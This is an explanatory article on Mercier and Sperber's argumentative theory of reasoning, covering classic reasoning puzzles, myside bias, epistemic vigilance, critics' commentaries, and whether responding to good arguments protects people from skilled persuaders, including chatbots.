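# The argumentative theory of reasoning and persuasion by strong arguments

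## The puzzle of human reasoning and the terms needed to discuss it

The argumentative theory of reasoning is a hypothesis in cognitive science that people reason mainly to find arguments that will persuade others and to judge the arguments others put to them. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed it in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). The older view, which goes back to Descartes and the ancient Greeks, is that the purpose of reasoning is to help a lone thinker correct first impressions and so reach better beliefs and decisions.

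The older view does not fit the evidence well. Since the 1960s, psychologists have found that people often fail simple problems in logic and probability. Suppose every card with a vowel also has an even number, and a certain card has no even number. It follows that the card has no vowel, yet according to a review Mercier and Sperber cite, about 40% of participants do not draw that conclusion. People are also one-sided when they defend opinions. In separate studies, Perkins and Kuhn gave participants a few minutes to think about a question, such as what causes failure at school, and then asked them to state and defend a view. Participants generally did not foresee counterarguments or prepare replies.

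But people sometimes reach the right answer by arguing with each other. About 10% of people solve the best-known of the logical problems alone, while about 80% solve it in small discussion groups. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* that most people, including specialists, underestimate this gain. It is odd that an ability meant for solitary thinking works so much better in groups.

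### Three problems

The best-known reasoning problem is the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1968. An experimenter explains that every card in a pack has a letter on one side and a number on the other, then lays out four of them showing, say, D, K, 3 and 7. The rule to test is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Participants must pick the cards, and only the cards, they would need to turn over to learn whether the rule holds for these four.

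The correct choice is D and 7. The D card would break the rule if it had anything other than a 3 on its back, and the 7 card would break it if it had a D on its back. The K card cannot break the rule, which applies only to cards with a D. The 3 card cannot break it either, though it is a tempting choice, because the rule allows other letters to be paired with a 3.

Most people choose the D alone or the D and the 3. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments, 104 of which used abstract rules like this one. Among the four standard selections in those 104, 36% were the D alone, 39% the D and the 3, and only 19% the correct pair. The success rate among all participants is lower, because many people pick some other combination. In one experiment that Ragni and colleagues reanalysed, 20 of the 351 participants chose the correct pair and 99 chose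 the D and the 3. That wrong answer probably tempts people because the rule mentions D and 3 but not 7, and a 3 with a D behind it would seem to support the rule.

Someone who sees the answer can still show it to someone who does not, by taking the cards one at a time and asking what on the back would break the rule. The listener needs no facts beyond the rule.

Experimenters have also used a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and asked participants to pick out the people who might be breaking it. The correct choices are the beer drinker and the person under age, who correspond to D and 7. With rules like this one, about permissions and duties, 64% of the standard selections were correct, so the failure is not a general inability to look for violations. Researchers still disagree about why the change helps so much. Ragni and colleagues count at least 15 theories of the task and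 call that number embarrassing for their field.

The bat-and-ball problem needs only primary-school arithmetic. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, but most people think of 10 cents. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05.

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, made this the first item of a three-item test and gave it to 3,428 people, most of them undergraduates. A third of them got no item right and 17% got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had the best scores, fewer than half got all three. People seem to be drawn to "10 cents" because of the numbers chosen. Kahneman and Frederick, in a passage that *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes, point out that $1.10 separates naturally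 into a dollar and ten cents, and that ten cents is about the right size for the answer. When a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel (which therefore costs 12 cents), the total has no such natural split, and people do far better.

Frederick also found "10 cents" crossed out beside "5 cents" in the margins of test papers, and never the reverse, so even people who solve the problem often think of the wrong answer first. Those who stay with the wrong answer have little sense that they are wrong. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%. Adding up the prices is enough to correct someone. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, whereas if the ball costs 5 cents, the bat costs $1.05 and the total is $1.10.

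The Paul and Linda problem has no numbers. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Participants are asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person, and they may answer yes, no, or that it cannot be determined.

The answer is yes, but most people choose the last option, for the sensible-sounding reason that nobody has told them whether Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Her status affects only which pair makes the answer true. People go wrong by noticing that her status is unknown and stopping there, without working through both cases. Her status would matter if the question were whether a married person is looking at another *married* person. The two cases would then give different answers, and "cannot be determined"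 would be correct.

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave the original problem to 215 people online and counted an answer as right only if the person could also justify it. Nineteen people (9%) passed. Another 166 gave the standard wrong answer for the standard reason, and their average confidence was 75%, compared with 85% for those who passed. Students at a Swiss university did better, with a 22% success rate. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) found that between 71% and 80% of participants in three online experiments began with the tempting wrong answer. They also asked French students to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on this problem and on the bat and ball problem. The most common rating among students who answered incorrectly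 was 10 on both problems.

These are all demonstrative problems (psychologists usually call them "intellective tasks"), meaning that someone can show that the correct answer is correct using knowledge that everyone present shares. Whether a problem is demonstrative depends partly on the people involved. As Trouche and colleagues note, following earlier work by Laughlin and Ellis, the person with the right answer must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it, and a lucky guesser lacks the ability. Whether a country should bring back conscription is not a demonstrative problem, because people may disagree about the facts and how to weigh them, and no derivation will settle the matter.

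Even in the bat and ball problem, a demonstrable answer does not persuade every listener. Meyer and Frederick ran 59 further studies, mostly on this one problem, with 72,310 participants. Their abstract, reproduced in *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams* (2023), reports that many people uphold their first answer even when directly confronted with simple arithmetic that contradicts it. In one version, described in *A Bat and Ball made me Sad*, the experimenters printed the correct answer under the question and asked people to type it in, and 23% failed to. Some of that is surely inattention, but the number is still large, and it limits what one can expect of even a perfect argument.

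### Inference, reasoning and argument

The usual explanation of these failures distinguishes two kinds of mental process. System 1 processes are fast, effortless and mostly reliable. Frederick's example is recognising one's mathematics teacher on entering a classroom. System 2 processes are slow and take effort, like working out the square root of 19,163 by hand. On this account, "10 cents" comes from System 1, and System 2, which many psychologists identify with reasoning, should catch the mistake. People who answer wrongly have either failed to engage System 2 or not used it well enough.

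Mercier and Sperber use "inference" for any process that forms a new belief from existing ones, usually without the person being aware of how. Inference happens constantly, in perception and the control of movement as well as in thought. Someone who glances at a stranger's face and expects aggression has made an inference but could not say how. Reasoning is a much rarer kind of inference in which someone forms or accepts a conclusion while attending to the reasons that support it.

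An argument is a conclusion presented together with reasons for accepting it. Unlike an inference, which is a process, an argument is something a person can write down, repeat or attack. An inference produces a conclusion, whereas an argument contains its conclusion as one of its parts. When a person argues for a belief, the steps of the argument follow a logical order, which may have nothing to do with the sequence of mental events that led to the belief.

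Mercier and Sperber illustrate this with Descartes's "I think, therefore I am." Nearly everyone believes in their own existence without having looked for a reason. Anyone who does want a reason will probably find Descartes's a good one at once, without being able to explain why it is good, which philosophers still dispute. Mercier and Sperber conclude that all arguments ultimately rest on intuitive judgements that one thing follows from another. One can break a long argument into short steps, but each step still has to strike the listener as sound, through a process as hidden as the one that recognises a face. Mercier (2025) puts the point more bluntly in *Reasoning and Argumentation*, describing reasoning as one more System 1 mechanism, specialised for finding and evaluating reasons in a social setting.

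If this is right, a listener has no direct access to how good an argument is. Argument strength is how much an argument should change a sensible listener's confidence. It can differ from perceived strength, which is how strong the argument seems. One participant whom Trouche and colleagues recorded argued that the ball must cost 10 cents because the bat costs $1 and the sum is $1.10. This argument has the form of a proof and presumably satisfied the participant, but it has no strength because the problem never said that the bat costs $1.

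### Producing arguments, judging them, and trusting people

People reason to find arguments for their own views, which is called production, and to judge arguments that others offer, which is called evaluation. In *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Mercier describes a couple, Sarah and Martin, choosing between a flat in Soho and one in Brooklyn. Martin wants Brooklyn and argues that his commute would be shorter. Sarah replies that hers would be longer. Martin answers that she travels to work only twice a week, while he goes every weekday. He could have anticipated her objection, but she might have raised many others, and waiting to hear hers was less work. Mercier therefore expects people to be biased and lazy when they produce arguments, but demanding and objective when they evaluate other people's. The claim about evaluation is the more surprising one, and much of the case for the theory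 depends on it.

When people produce reasons, they show myside bias, the tendency to look for reasons that support their own view. Many psychologists call it confirmation bias, but that term also covers cases where people simply rely on a belief without looking for support. In Mercier and Sperber's example, a man who remembers putting his keys in his trousers looks for them there. He does not search his jacket for evidence against his belief, but he is not defending the belief either. In one experiment on myside bias that Mercier describes, participants guessed which of two paintings other people would prefer and could then choose reviews to read by their titles. They tended to choose reviews that seemed likely to favour the painting they had picked. Intelligence gives little protection against this bias, and in some studies the best reasoners or the best-informed people were the most biased.

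Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental checks that people apply to a speaker and a message before believing the message. Mercier and Sperber pick out two as the most important: people adjust their trust to how competent and well-meaning the speaker seems, and they compare the message with what they already believe. Children take a speaker's competence into account to some degree from as young as three, and learn to distrust ill-intentioned speakers between about three and six. Listeners usually reject a message that clashes with their beliefs if they have no special reason to trust the speaker. An argument can still persuade them, because the speaker can start from premises they already accept and show that rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it.

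An argument frees the listener from having to trust the speaker only to the extent that the listener can check its premises. In the bat and ball problem, the listener can check all of them. But suppose Martin tells Sarah to take subway line B because line A was not working this morning. His reason is a good one if it is true, but she has only his word that it is.

The discussion so far has assumed that arguments come from people, who have opinions to defend and limited time to look for reasons. A large language model is an AI system trained on text that can hold a conversation and argue for a position it is assigned. It can argue for or against conscription with equal fluency and knowledge, depending on what its operator asks for. Mercier acknowledges, in a short passage on chatbots, that conversations with such systems can change attitudes substantially and for some time. A model told to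 defend the 10-cent answer has a weak case, because anyone can add up the prices. Most questions that people care about can't be checked so easily, so listeners have to rely on how strong the argument seems and on facts that the model itself has supplied. The question is whether responding to good arguments protects people from systems that can argue well for any side, or makes them especially easy for those systems to persuade.

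## The claim that reasoning evolved for argument

Whether responsiveness to argument protects people depends partly on why they have it. Mercier and Sperber argue that people have it because, while reasoning was evolving, those who could be persuaded by arguments did better on the whole than those who could not.

### From communication to argument

Communication lasts in a species only if both senders and receivers gain from it, because otherwise one side stops taking part. Mercier and Sperber take this point from the study of animal signals, where there is a constant threat that senders will profit by misleading receivers. Some signals guarantee their own truth. A deer with large antlers must be strong enough to carry them, and anyone who says "I am not mute" has proved it. Most of what people tell each other carries no such guarantee, since a person can say there is a bear across the river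 just as easily when there isn't one.

Listeners therefore need epistemic vigilance. But its two main checks are trust in the speaker and coherence with existing beliefs, and a listener who used only one of them would lose good information. Relying on trust alone would mean ignoring every true report from a stranger, while people who rejected whatever clashed with their existing beliefs would never correct those beliefs. When a highly trusted person says something surprising, the listener has to give up some of the trust or some of the old belief, and usually makes the less disruptive change. If the listener trusts the speaker only moderately, that often means dismissing the message, even when it is true and both people would have gained if the listener had accepted it.

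A speaker whom the listener doesn't trust enough to believe can try to raise that trust, for instance by mentioning that she is a doctor, or she can offer an argument, which shows the listener that rejecting her conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it. Coherence checking begins as the listener's defence, and speakers then exploit it by showing that their claims are coherent. Speakers who argue well get more of their messages accepted, and listeners who judge arguments well can accept true messages that they would not have taken on trust. Improvement on one side creates pressure for improvement on the other. On this account, reasoning is the ability to produce and assess such arguments.

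Mercier illustrates the idea by imagining two ancestors who cannot reason. When they disagree about what to do, neither can convince the other, and they may fail to cooperate.

This account does not require speakers to be honest. They argue for whatever it benefits them to have others believe, and may offer a bad argument hoping nobody notices. But listeners have to benefit overall. In *Evolution and the Enigma of Reason* (Boyd, 2018), an interview about their later book, Mercier and Sperber argued that if reasons had manipulated people more often than they enlightened them, people would have evolved to stop listening. This claim is about the average over past conversations, most of which, they add, were between people who were cooperating. It does not guarantee that listeners benefit from any particular conversation, or from a new kind of speaker.

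The account also doesn't depend on selection between groups. In the same interview, they say it points against such selection. If evolution had aligned the interests of everyone in a group, people could have taken each other's word, and a demanding mechanism for producing and checking reasons would have had little use.

The steps so far are plausible, and the early ones are standard biology. But they show only that arguing would have been useful to creatures who could do it. There is hardly any archaeological evidence about whether early humans argued. Anthropologists have repeatedly seen people arguing in small-scale societies, which shows that arguing is widespread but not that reasoning evolved for it. So the case depends on how well reasoning, as it works today, is suited to arguing.

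### Intuitions about reasons

If judging an argument always required another argument, nobody would ever finish judging one. Mercier and Sperber avoid this regress by treating the basic judgement as an intuition. People already have specialised mechanisms for forming ideas about ideas, including one that produces intuitions about what other people think and another that produces intuitions about what speakers mean. Mercier and Sperber propose a further mechanism that takes a conclusion and a possible reason for it and produces a sense that the reason is strong or weak.

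People ordinarily use "reasoning" to mean the conscious acts of linking the steps of an argument, saying them aloud and accepting the conclusion. But each step is convincing because of an intuition. When someone gives up the answer "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem, an intuition about a reason has outweighed an intuition about a price, without a separate, higher faculty overruling the intuitions. Reasoning can seem like such a faculty because its mechanism works on reasons about any subject, even though it deals only with the relation between reasons and conclusions.

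In their later work, Mercier and Sperber call this mechanism a module. They told Boyd they mean a specialised and fairly autonomous part of a larger system, with its own history of evolution or development. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had used the word much more narrowly, for a mechanism that runs automatically and ignores context. In *The enigma is not entirely dispelled*, a review of the later book, Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford agree that reasoning is a type of intuition but ask in what sense, if any, it is a module. Defined this loosely, the word adds little to "specialised mechanism", and the rest of the theory doesn't depend on it.

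A more serious gap is that the theory doesn't explain how the mechanism reaches its verdicts. Khlentzos and Stevenson raised this in a commentary published with the 2011 paper. They asked how people can construct supporting arguments if they are aware of their intuitive conclusions but not of how they reached them. Mercier and Sperber replied that they were still working this out.

Oaksford's commentary supplies part of what is missing, a standard for what the intuitions should track. In a hypothetical bird sanctuary, a tenth of the birds are swans, half the swans are white, and a tenth of all the birds are white. One visitor argues that a certain bird is white because it is a swan. If it is a swan, the chance that it is white rises from 10% to 50%. Another visitor answers that the bird is not a swan and so is not white. This is a logical fallacy, since some white birds are not swans. Yet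 if the bird is not a swan, there is a 94% chance that it is not white, because only 5 in every 90 of the other birds are white. The second visitor's conclusion is more likely to be true, but the argument raises its probability only from 90% to 94%. The first visitor's argument is stronger, in the sense that it should change a listener's confidence more.

To see this, a listener has to know roughly how many swans there are and how many are white, and neither argument contains those figures. Two people with equally sound intuitions about reasons could judge the same argument very differently if only one of them knew about the sanctuary.

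### What "function" means and how to test a claim about it

In biology, a function of a trait is an effect that helps explain why the trait evolved and persisted. Skin can display tattoos, but that is not why people have skin. A trait may have several functions, and biologists can sometimes identify the main one from its design. People use their feet for both running and walking, but standing with the heel on the ground suits walking better, which is evidence that walking is the main function of feet. Similarly, Mercier and Sperber claim that argument is the main function of reasoning because reasoning is best adapted to it. They accept that other benefits may also have helped reasoning evolve.

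A common objection to evolutionary psychology is that it consists of "just-so stories", accounts of the past invented to fit the facts. Mercier responds by comparing reasoning to a hammer. Someone who thinks hammers are for driving screws can try one on a screw, see how badly it works, and drop the idea. Similarly, researchers can work out what strengths and weaknesses reasoning should have if it evolved for argument, then look for them in living people.

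This fairly answers the charge that the theory is untestable, but the test is weaker than it sounds. A good fit favours a theory only if its rivals fit worse, and Mercier and Sperber concede that most of their predictions also follow from other theories. They claim that their theory explains more findings with a single idea, and that it explains why the biases exist at all. Many of the findings also came before the theory. Mercier says the theory started from the clash between decades of poor performance in reasoning experiments and the assumption that reasoning should help individuals think, so that poor performance can't count as a successful prediction. Experiments designed after 2011 are better tests.

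Opfer and Sloutsky, in another commentary, turned the example of the foot against the theory. To show that feet are designed for walking, one has to show that a differently shaped foot would walk worse. Showing that walking strengthens the foot is not enough. Likewise, the finding that people reason better when they argue shows that arguing helps reasoning, but supporting the theory requires showing that reasoning helps people argue. Their logic is sound, but the objection could be met with evidence that listeners in a discussion yield to better reasons, and not just to more confident or more emotional speakers. Mercier and Sperber cite transcripts of groups working on the selection task in which most members changed their answer only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that it was wrong.

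### The predictions

The theory makes five main predictions. The 2011 paper names results that would refute the predictions about judging arguments and myside bias. The other entries in the right-hand column follow from the reasoning behind each prediction.

| Prediction | Why the theory leads to it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People judge other people's arguments well | Listeners who could not tell good arguments from bad would lose by listening | People who care about being right accept weak arguments as readily as strong ones |
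| Reasoning gives its best results in discussion | Disagreement between people is the setting it evolved for | People who disagree and want the right answer do no better after exchanging arguments than they did alone |
| People show myside bias when they produce arguments | A speaker needs reasons for the speaker's own side | People put the bias aside easily, or listeners with nothing to defend are just as one-sided |
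| People who reason alone mostly look for support for what they already think | They are preparing for a possible challenge | Lone thinkers regularly test and overturn their first answers |
| People favour choices that are easy to justify, even over better ones | They may have to defend the choice | Expecting to explain a choice has no effect, or reliably leads people to the better option |

Evidence that people judge arguments well would not favour the theory over its rivals, since almost any view of what reasoning is for allows for this, but evidence that they judge them badly would refute it. Harrell and Wolfe, in separate commentaries, argued that people do fail this test, because those without training are poor at identifying the parts of a written argument and at writing one. Mercier and Sperber replied that someone can speak a language fluently without knowing what a verb is. The comparison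 is reasonable, but it means they must show that people argue well in live disagreements, where they have something at stake.

The theory implies that discussion improves reasoning only where people disagree and have a common interest in the truth. When everyone already agrees, members add reasons for the shared view and nobody challenges them, so opinions should become more extreme. Sternberg objected to the prediction about discussion by pointing to groups of clever officials who talked each other into disastrous decisions. But polarisation in like-minded groups is not evidence against the theory, because the theory includes that condition in advance.

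The prediction about myside bias is less clear than it looks. Mercier and Sperber write that the genuine bias should occur only in argumentative situations, but on the next page they write that finding it *only* in argumentative settings would be evidence against their theory. The two statements are consistent only if an "argumentative situation" includes a person preparing alone for an argument that may never happen. That seems to be what they mean, since they hold that much private reasoning anticipates the need to argue. But it makes the prediction harder to test, because nearly any private thought about a debatable matter could count as preparation.

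There is also some doubt about whether the bias helps a speaker. Wolfe reported experiments in which readers found essays more convincing when the writer raised and rebutted the other side's points. If reasoning evolved to persuade, people should therefore look for objections in advance. Under the theory, they don't because in conversation it takes less effort to let the other person raise an objection and then answer it. Essays, which allow no reply, are a recent invention. This explains the essay results well enough, but the theory then relies on saving effort as well as on persuasion to account for the bias.

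The prediction about choices is the most distinctive of the five, because the option that is easiest to defend may not be the best one. In an experiment by Simonson, people chose between a cheaper, lower-quality beer and a more expensive, better one. Some people also saw a third beer, which cost more than the better beer but was no higher in quality. Its presence led more people to choose the better beer of the original pair, apparently because "it's as good as that one and costs less" is an easy reason to give. In their commentary, Connolly and Reb reported that requiring people to justify their choice to others made this effect stronger, as the theory predicts. But prompting people to think about regret, and so to justify the choice to themselves, eliminated the effect. It seems people can sometimes reject a shallow reason without anyone to argue with. Mercier and Sperber answer that a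 mechanism for avoiding regret need not involve reasoning in their sense.

Another of Mercier and Sperber's examples is weaker. When people were offered either a two-ounce chocolate shaped like a cockroach or a half-ounce one shaped like a heart, 68% took the cockroach, although 54% thought they would enjoy the heart more. Mercier and Sperber call this a mistake that people make because a feeling of disgust is hard to defend. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran reply that an ancestor who took four times as much food would have chosen well.

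### *The Enigma of Reason* and justifying oneself

Mercier and Sperber restated the theory in a book, *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), where they call it "interactionist" and contrast it with the "intellectualist" view that reason serves the individual thinker. The most important change is that justifying oneself is now a main function of reason, alongside convincing others and evaluating the reasons they give. In the 2011 paper, justification was one more use of an ability to argue, and people looked for reasons for their own decisions because someone might challenge them.

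Suppose a man misses a hunt and explains that his child was ill. His companions learn that he regards a sick child as a good excuse, that he will probably stay at home again in similar circumstances, and that he can hardly object when one of them does the same. According to a passage Boyd quotes from the book, people who give a reason for what they did accept responsibility and commit themselves to being guided by similar reasons in future. That commitment matters more to the audience than whether the reason actually caused the behaviour. This helps to explain the well-known finding that people are often wrong about why they did things, which would look like a defect if reasoning were a faculty for examining one's own thinking, as the intellectualist view holds.

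Adding justification as a second function of reasoning makes the theory more realistic, because much everyday reason-giving is excuse and explanation. It also makes the theory harder to refute. If someone alone comes up with a weak reason for a decision already made, a defender of the theory can now call it either preparation for an argument or practice at self-justification. The two functions have different standards, since a reason must move a listener who disagrees in order to persuade them but need only be acceptable to serve as a justification. A justification is informative only if listeners can hold the speaker to it later.

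According to the interview, reason depends on language, so the pressure for it to evolve reached full force only once some form of speech existed. On this view, reason has no precursor in other animals. Crows and apes solve problems, sometimes by elaborate inferences, but those inferences are not about reasons.

In his review *Why reason?* (2018), the philosopher Kim Sterelny finds the book's evolutionary case well made, apart from a few minor complaints. Other readers accept that reasoning is closely tied to social life but disagree about its function.

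### Reasoning as correction of one's own intuitions

Mercier and Sperber want to replace the view that reasoning evolved to improve individual thinking, which they attribute to Kahneman, Stanovich and Evans. In Kahneman's version, slow System 2 reasoning corrects the mistakes of fast System 1 intuition. Mercier and Sperber object that reasoning also introduces new mistakes, and that people who reason about an intuitive answer tend to defend it rather than correct it.

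If reasoning evolved to correct one's own errors, as the corrective theory holds, people should look hardest for faults in their own first answers, whether or not anyone else is present. Myside bias is the opposite tendency. Limited working memory, which defenders of the corrective theory can cite, cannot be the whole explanation, because people readily find counterexamples to conclusions they dislike, although the task is no easier. This is the best argument for preferring the argumentative theory to the corrective one.

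Some evidence also supports the corrective view. De Neys pointed out in a commentary that people take longer over problems in which logic conflicts with an intuitive belief, even though they often answer wrongly. Stupple and Ball added that people spend longest on invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Someone looking only for support would find it quickly in such arguments. Mercier and Sperber reply that people try to assess logical validity because the instructions ask them to, and that the failure of most people at tasks requiring little computation still needs explaining. The timing data show that people working alone make some attempt to check themselves, but not that reasoning evolved for this purpose.

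Evans took the middle position that reasoning may have evolved for argument and then become useful for something else, as traits often do. He argued that animals can learn to repeat what has worked before, but only humans can think through the consequences of something that has never happened. He gave the example of politicians, who have refrained from using nuclear weapons against their enemies since 1945, presumably because they foresaw the results. Mercier and Sperber suggest that people foresee such consequences through imagination and simulation, which may be separate from reasoning.

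Much of this disagreement is about what to call reasoning. Their definition requires attending to reasons, which excludes most planning and much of what psychologists have studied as reasoning. Mascarenhas (2019), reviewing the book, makes this his main criticism. He credits the interactionist theory with identifying one part of human reasoning and showing that it differs from the rest. But he finds it no better than its predecessors as a foundation for psychologists' decades of work on the other parts. So even if the theory is right about arguments, it does not follow that the ability to think a problem through alone evolved for arguing.

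### Reasoning as inner dialogue or joint planning

Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran offered a compromise based on the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky. People learn to argue with others, then turn the practice inwards to help them reach conclusions. In this account, too, reasoning has a social origin. It also raises a puzzle for the argumentative theory. If the aim is to persuade, discussion should make people more agile in defending their own views, yet Mercier and Sperber celebrate the fact that people in groups change their minds. They answer that this objection overlooks the listener, since reasoning evolved in part to make people change their minds for good reasons. This is a good answer, but it depends heavily on the claim that people evaluate arguments well. The two commentators admit that their own account gives an individual no good reason to prefer support over counterevidence,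 so myside bias fits it badly.

In a further reply, Mercier and Sperber asked why reasoning should take the form of a dialogue if it is for solitary thought. They said that programmers do not usually build reasoning software as two debaters. This point was fair in 2011 but is weaker now. In 2025 Mercier himself noted that discussions between chatbots appear to reproduce the benefits of discussion between people, so dialogue can evidently be a sensible design for a system whose only aim is the right answer.

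Other accounts emphasize cooperation. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and the philosopher Andy Norman have each suggested that people came to exchange reasons in order to agree on what to do together. Frankish similarly proposed in a commentary that the main function of reasoning may be collective inquiry, because groups that reason together are so good at finding correct solutions.

It is hard to find a result that separates these ideas from the argumentative theory. All of them imply good performance in groups. They can also explain myside bias with Mercier and Sperber's own explanation, that it is efficient for each person to argue for one option and leave the criticism to others. The supposed difference is distrust, since on the argumentative theory reasons would be unnecessary without it. But two hunters who fully trust each other's honesty may still disagree because only one has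 seen the tracks. And since Mercier and Sperber count doubts about a speaker's competence as a lack of trust, the difference nearly disappears. It becomes a matter of degree: if cooperation came first, people should examine an ally's reasons about as carefully as a stranger's whenever a joint decision depends on them, whereas if distrust was the main cause, they should examine the ally's reasons noticeably less carefully.

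Frankish also suggested that people argue with their future selves. Someone who has settled on a plan collects reasons for it to avoid abandoning it later, which would produce one-sided reasoning in private. Mercier and Sperber reply that natural selection would have strengthened people's resolve directly. This reply is not very convincing, because evolution often adapts whatever is already there, as in their own account, where speakers exploit a check that listeners had developed for another purpose.

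### Reasoning as display, and reasoning as culture

Dessalles agreed that reasoning is for argument but asked how arguing benefits the arguer. Better shared knowledge benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing, so it cannot explain why individuals evolved to supply it. He proposed that people argue to show off, and that improved knowledge is a side effect. In his account, humans first checked what others said for inconsistencies to catch liars. Those who exposed a lie in public gained status, and those accused of inconsistency needed to explain it away to restore their standing. He observed that people argue endlessly about trivial things, and that scholars would probably be less eager to write commentaries on the paper if the journal left out their names.

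Mercier and Sperber reply that they never relied on benefits to the group, because a speaker who persuades someone gains directly. They add that people who wanted to impress would search for the best possible argument and polish it. Instead, people tend to use the first passable argument that comes to mind and try another if it fails. Mercier and Sperber therefore compare reasoning to a crow's plain tail rather than a peacock's showy one. This evidence counts against display as the main function of reasoning, but people may still sometimes reason to impress. Myside bias does not help to decide between the two accounts, since both predict it.

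Pietraszewski's proposal gives more reason to doubt that good arguments will win. He suggests that people often use agreement and disagreement to show whose side they are on. If so, who is arguing should matter as much as what they say, and listeners should find an argument better when it comes from an ally. But on the argumentative theory, the great advantage of an argument is that listeners can judge it on its merits even when the speaker is untrustworthy. Mercier and Sperber welcome Pietraszewski's observation and accept that polarisation may serve to show whose side people are on, but they attribute it to a wider set of social abilities that interact with argument. Reasoning and group loyalty may well both influence the same conversation, in which case a listener's response will depend on which of them the topic brings out.

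The remaining possibility is that skill in argument is largely a product of culture. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes disputes that reason is a module, that myside bias is an adaptation, and that any adaptation here must have served individuals and not groups. She would rather ask how social and cultural surroundings shape the way people produce and evaluate arguments. Kuhn's commentary gives this emphasis some support. Kuhn and her colleagues had young adolescents debate serious issues by computer over many months. At first the pupils set out their own views and largely ignored their opponents'. Later they attacked each other's arguments and defended their own in long exchanges. Afterwards they wrote better individual essays on a new topic than a matched group did, and more often dealt with both sides.

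An adaptation can still improve with practice, as language does, so results like these do not refute the evolutionary claim. A culture whose members could not reason, or would not argue, would come closer to refuting it, but Mercier and Sperber say that nobody has reported one. People in illiterate societies solve logical problems in suitable contexts, and Asia's intellectual history is as full of debate as Europe's. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge, however, that the evidence from outside Western countries is thin. Even if reasoning and argument were universal, that would not prove that reasoning evolved for argument, since people everywhere have disagreements to resolve and might have invented the same way of resolving them. If culture does much to shape reasoning, people's skill at judging arguments will reflect the kinds of arguers they have had to deal with.

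## Why responding to good arguments could protect people or expose them

A person who responds to good arguments gives more weight to strong reasons than to weak ones. This protects them from a skilful speaker if true claims usually have stronger reasons behind them and the person can tell which reasons are strong. Those who think people are well protected believe both conditions mostly hold. Others think people are exposed because a speaker with enough skill and patience can find reasons for a false claim that seem just as strong as the reasons for a true one.

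### Openness that depends on vigilance

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that responding to good arguments protects people. He explained the book's main ideas in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. His argument begins with the evolutionary point that listeners would stop listening if communication didn't benefit them on average. He thinks our ancestors started out wary, whereas many people imagine an arms race in which gullible listeners gradually became harder to fool. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to show them where something is, because they live among others they have little reason to trust. If the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans was similar, our ancestors began by ignoring almost everything and accepted more as they got better at checking it. Mercier calls the result "open vigilance", his newer name for epistemic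 vigilance.

The order of events matters because it suggests what people do when their checks fail. If gullibility came first, a speaker who got past the checks would find a listener ready to believe anything. If people became open only because they could check, a listener with nothing to check should go back to ignoring the message, and the usual mistake would be to reject something true. Mercier believes that rejecting true information is the main problem today. People who refuse vaccines or think an election was stolen have heard and rejected the accurate version, but they have also accepted an inaccurate one, so these examples show both kinds of mistake.

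The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that people's vigilance evolved in a different world. Our ancestors' tastes led them to a healthy diet, but food companies now design snacks to exploit those tastes, and professional persuaders might exploit vigilance in the same way. Mercier accepted the comparison but replied that even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%. But a small daily excess is enough to make someone overweight over the years, and small errors of belief could accumulate too.

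Mercier thinks people are sensible to ignore most of what they disagree with when they can't tell where information comes from and can't argue back. Among friends, family and colleagues, he thinks they mostly change their minds when they should. A chatbot has features of both settings. It answers objections one by one, as a friend would, so people may be as open to its arguments as they are in conversation. But they may know as little about where its claims come from, or who decided what it should argue for, as they would with an anonymous leaflet.

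### Why the truth might have an advantage

Judging arguments well protects people from falsehoods only if true claims tend to have better arguments than false ones. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander makes the best-known case that they do in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a 2017 essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He divides the ways to win a dispute into symmetric weapons, which work equally well for either side, and asymmetric ones, which work better for the side that is right. Violence is symmetric because being right does not make anyone a better fighter. Moving documentaries are also symmetric, since a health agency can film a smoker with lung cancer and a tobacco company can film someone whose cancer came from asbestos. A side that relies on such methods should expect to win about half the time, by luck. Logical debate is asymmetric because, in good conditions, the side that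 is right can offer stronger evidence.

Good debate requires that two people who disagree choose to talk, each hoping to persuade the other but accepting that they might be persuaded themselves. They must also respect each other, stick to the subject and have no audience to impress. Alexander thinks political disputes rarely come close to meeting these conditions, so he rejects the common complaint that people have tried debate and found it useless. He compares good debate with psychotherapy, in which a patient who believes that everyone hates her may spend months testing that belief with a therapist before she begins to doubt it.

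He expects debate to work slowly even when people do it well. After he published a case against voting for Donald Trump, several Trump supporters told him it was the best they had read, but he knew of no sudden conversions. Two readers who leaned towards Hillary Clinton said that other readers' replies had brought them uncomfortably close to changing sides. People who comment on such a blog are hardly typical, and their responses do not show that the truth had the advantage, since arguments moved readers in both directions.

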